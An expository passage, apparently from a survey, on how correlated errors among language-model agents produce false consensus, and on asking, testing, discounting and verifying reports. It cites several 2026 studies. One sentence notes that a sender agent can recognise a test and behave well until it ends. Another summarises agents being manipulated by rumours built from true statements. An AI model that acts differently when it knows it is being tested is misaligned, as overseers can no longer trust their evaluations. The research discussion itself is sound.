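Agents may agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, and three agents who are each right 70 percent of the time all say yes. If their errors are independent, each report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. Together they give odds of 12.7 to 1, or 93 percent confidence. If the three are copies of one model that always make the same errors, the second and third reports add nothing, and confidence stays at 70 percent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states the general rule that independent reports add in log odds, while perfectly correlated ones count as one.

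A receiver often doesn't know whether the reporters are all copies or independent. The table shows how confident it should be if it gives some probability to their all being copies and otherwise treats them as independent.

| Probability that they are copies | Three agree | Ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 87% | 76% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

If an agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the reports it receives were all copied from one source, and each source is right 70 percent of the time, ten agreeing reports are weaker evidence than three. Ten independent sources would rarely all agree, so their agreement raises the probability of copying to about 80 percent.

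Language models differ, but their errors are far from independent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this produces false consensus, which can arise because agents share an underlying model or because they conform to what others have already said. The paper reports that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing evenly and independently among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time.

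Agents can also make the same errors when they model other minds. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had copies of a language model interpret a teammate in Hanabi. All three observers of a teammate were wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Most of the excess arose because some teammates were hard for any observer to read, which alone would make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as under independence. Replacing the copies with different models would therefore prevent only some of the excess joint errors.

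Mixing models still helps. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), answers that different models agree on are more accurate when the models' errors are less correlated, while asking one model repeatedly reproduces its errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, of the combinations it tested, leading commercial models mixed with open-weight ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so a group of only the best models may be less diverse.

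Diversity makes other agents harder to understand, because projection works well only on partners that think like the agent itself. In the example with three reports, suppose the reporters are independent but so unfamiliar that the receiver misreads each yes or no 10 percent of the time. Each report, as the receiver reads it, is then correct 66 percent of the time instead of 70. Three that agree justify 88 percent confidence, still well above the 70 percent that three copies justify. Copies would be better only if the receiver misread almost a third of the messages, or if it misread all of them in the same way.

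### How beliefs spread among language models

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, tested what kind of diversity matters when models influence each other. They connected 48 agents in a network and asked each whether a medical statement was correct, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma". Over ten rounds, every agent saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, along with their roles, and answered again. The researchers used 20 statements and 32 networks, and compared four populations:

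- copies of one general model with the same role;
- copies of that model with random roles, such as chemist or mathematician;
- a mixture of the general model and 14 specialist versions, with random roles;
- the same mixture, with roles that matched each model's specialism.

Across 2,560 runs, Savcisens and colleagues found that giving copies of a model different roles changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but had little effect on how far the population moved towards consensus. Specialist models had a large effect, and some agents consistently influenced their neighbours more than others. In an earlier version of the study, with 1,280 runs, they made the stronger claim that specialists more than doubled the shift in consensus.

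A developer who tells one model to play a doctor, a chemist and a lawyer should therefore not count their agreement as three opinions. The study also shows why mixed populations are harder to predict. A simple statistical model could reproduce the overall level of consensus from each agent's current belief and the mix of beliefs in the population, but in mixed populations, knowing which language model an agent ran on also helped predict what it would believe. All 15 models were small and came from the same family, so the study provides little evidence about populations of more varied systems. Its measure of consensus also doesn't show whether the agents were right.

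*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared groups of language models with groups of people who had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards one must turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each agent the answer that one participant had held before the discussion, then let the agents discuss the task. The agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, depending on the type of model. Part of the original difference arose because about a fifth of the participants never posted a message, but a gap of this size remained after Shao corrected for participation. Groups that agreed were not reliably more accurate.

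Models may also rely on the wrong partners. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025) simulated a 1966 experiment by Milton Rokeach and Louis Mezei on belief congruence, the tendency to prefer people who share one's beliefs. The language models showed this tendency more strongly than people do, and it made them worse at tasks involving misinformation and learning. In the network emergency, an agent with this bias would have relied on the three peers that shared its mistake. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

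### Whom to tell and whom to ask

Agents also have to decide who should receive their information. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 160 workplace scenarios with three to five agents. In one, a manager, a human resources agent and a finance agent plan layoffs, and the human resources agent must not reveal that a certain employee is on protected leave. Agents could write to everyone or send private messages. Another language model judged whether they shared the right facts with the right partners, asked for what they needed, worked quickly and kept secrets.

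The best combination of model and method, GPT-5 with an added step for reasoning about the other agents, scored 0.62 out of 1. Asking was the main weakness, with scores from 0.13 to 0.32 across all models and methods. In 79.8 percent of these failures the agent never asked, in 10.3 percent it asked the wrong partner, and in 9.9 percent it used the wrong channel. Agents usually exchanged most of their information in the first four rounds, although conversations lasted about 18.

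YS and colleagues also tested whether it helps the agent, GPT-4o, to keep notes on what others know and want. For comparison, they had it keep equally long notes on only its own plans.

| Notes | Sharing | Asking | Serious privacy violations | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.15 | 9.2% | 0.15 |
| About its own plans | 0.47 | 0.33 | 7.1% | 0.33 |
| About the other agents | 0.54 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 0.40 |

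Much of the improvement came from keeping notes of any kind. Keeping notes about the other agents helped the agent share more while leaking less, so the two goals need not conflict. But it asked better questions when it tracked its own plans, perhaps because those notes showed what it was still missing. GPT-4o was already old by 2026, and GPT-5 gained much less from notes about others, rising from 0.53 to 0.61.

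### When to ask, test, discount or verify

Asking is most useful when a partner may have seen something the agent has not, and the agent should ask for the evidence as well as the conclusion. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) studied groups of agents in which some lacked evidence that others had. When agents received a sender's own restatement instead of the original evidence, their accuracy fell by 35 to 51 percentage points. A neutral paraphrase lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, so the harm came mostly from what senders added or changed when they restated the evidence.

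If an agent doubts a sender's perception, the sender's answer to a question may contain the same mistake, so it is better to test the sender on a case where the correct answer is known. In the earlier example, replaying a past overload would make the receiver 95 percent sure which type of sender it had, whatever the sender replied. Tests take time, so they are worth running mainly with partners the agent will meet again. They give weaker evidence of honesty than of perception, because a sender that recognises a test can behave well until it ends.

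When an agent can neither ask nor test, it can fall back on discounting. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes a filter that gives less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated. A receiver can also reduce the correlation by collecting every report before the senders see each other's. This prevents conformity but not errors from a shared model. The fragility theorems give another reason to collect reports this way, since populations learn more safely when some of their evidence doesn't depend on what others have said.

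Whether to verify depends on the stakes and on how independent the reports are. Suppose acting on a report gains 10 if it is true and loses 50 if it is false, while doing nothing earns 0. With three independent reports and 93 percent confidence, acting has an expected payoff of about 5.6. A perfect check would raise this to 9.3, so it is worth up to about 3.6. With three copies and 70 percent confidence, acting would lose 8 on average, so the agent should do nothing unless it can check, and a perfect check is worth up to 7. Verification is therefore worth almost twice as much when the reports come from copies, even though all three reports agree in both cases.

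What the agent verifies also matters. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) separates persuasive wording from evidence that a system can check, such as tool outputs, verified citations and signed sensor readings. A signed reading would not have prevented the network outage, however, because the measurement was accurate and only the conclusion was wrong. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found a similar problem. Agents accepted rumours built from true statements more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or by a judge who could see the original material. The paper suggests that systems record which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent has added. A later agent can then check those connections and see when several reports rely on the same one.
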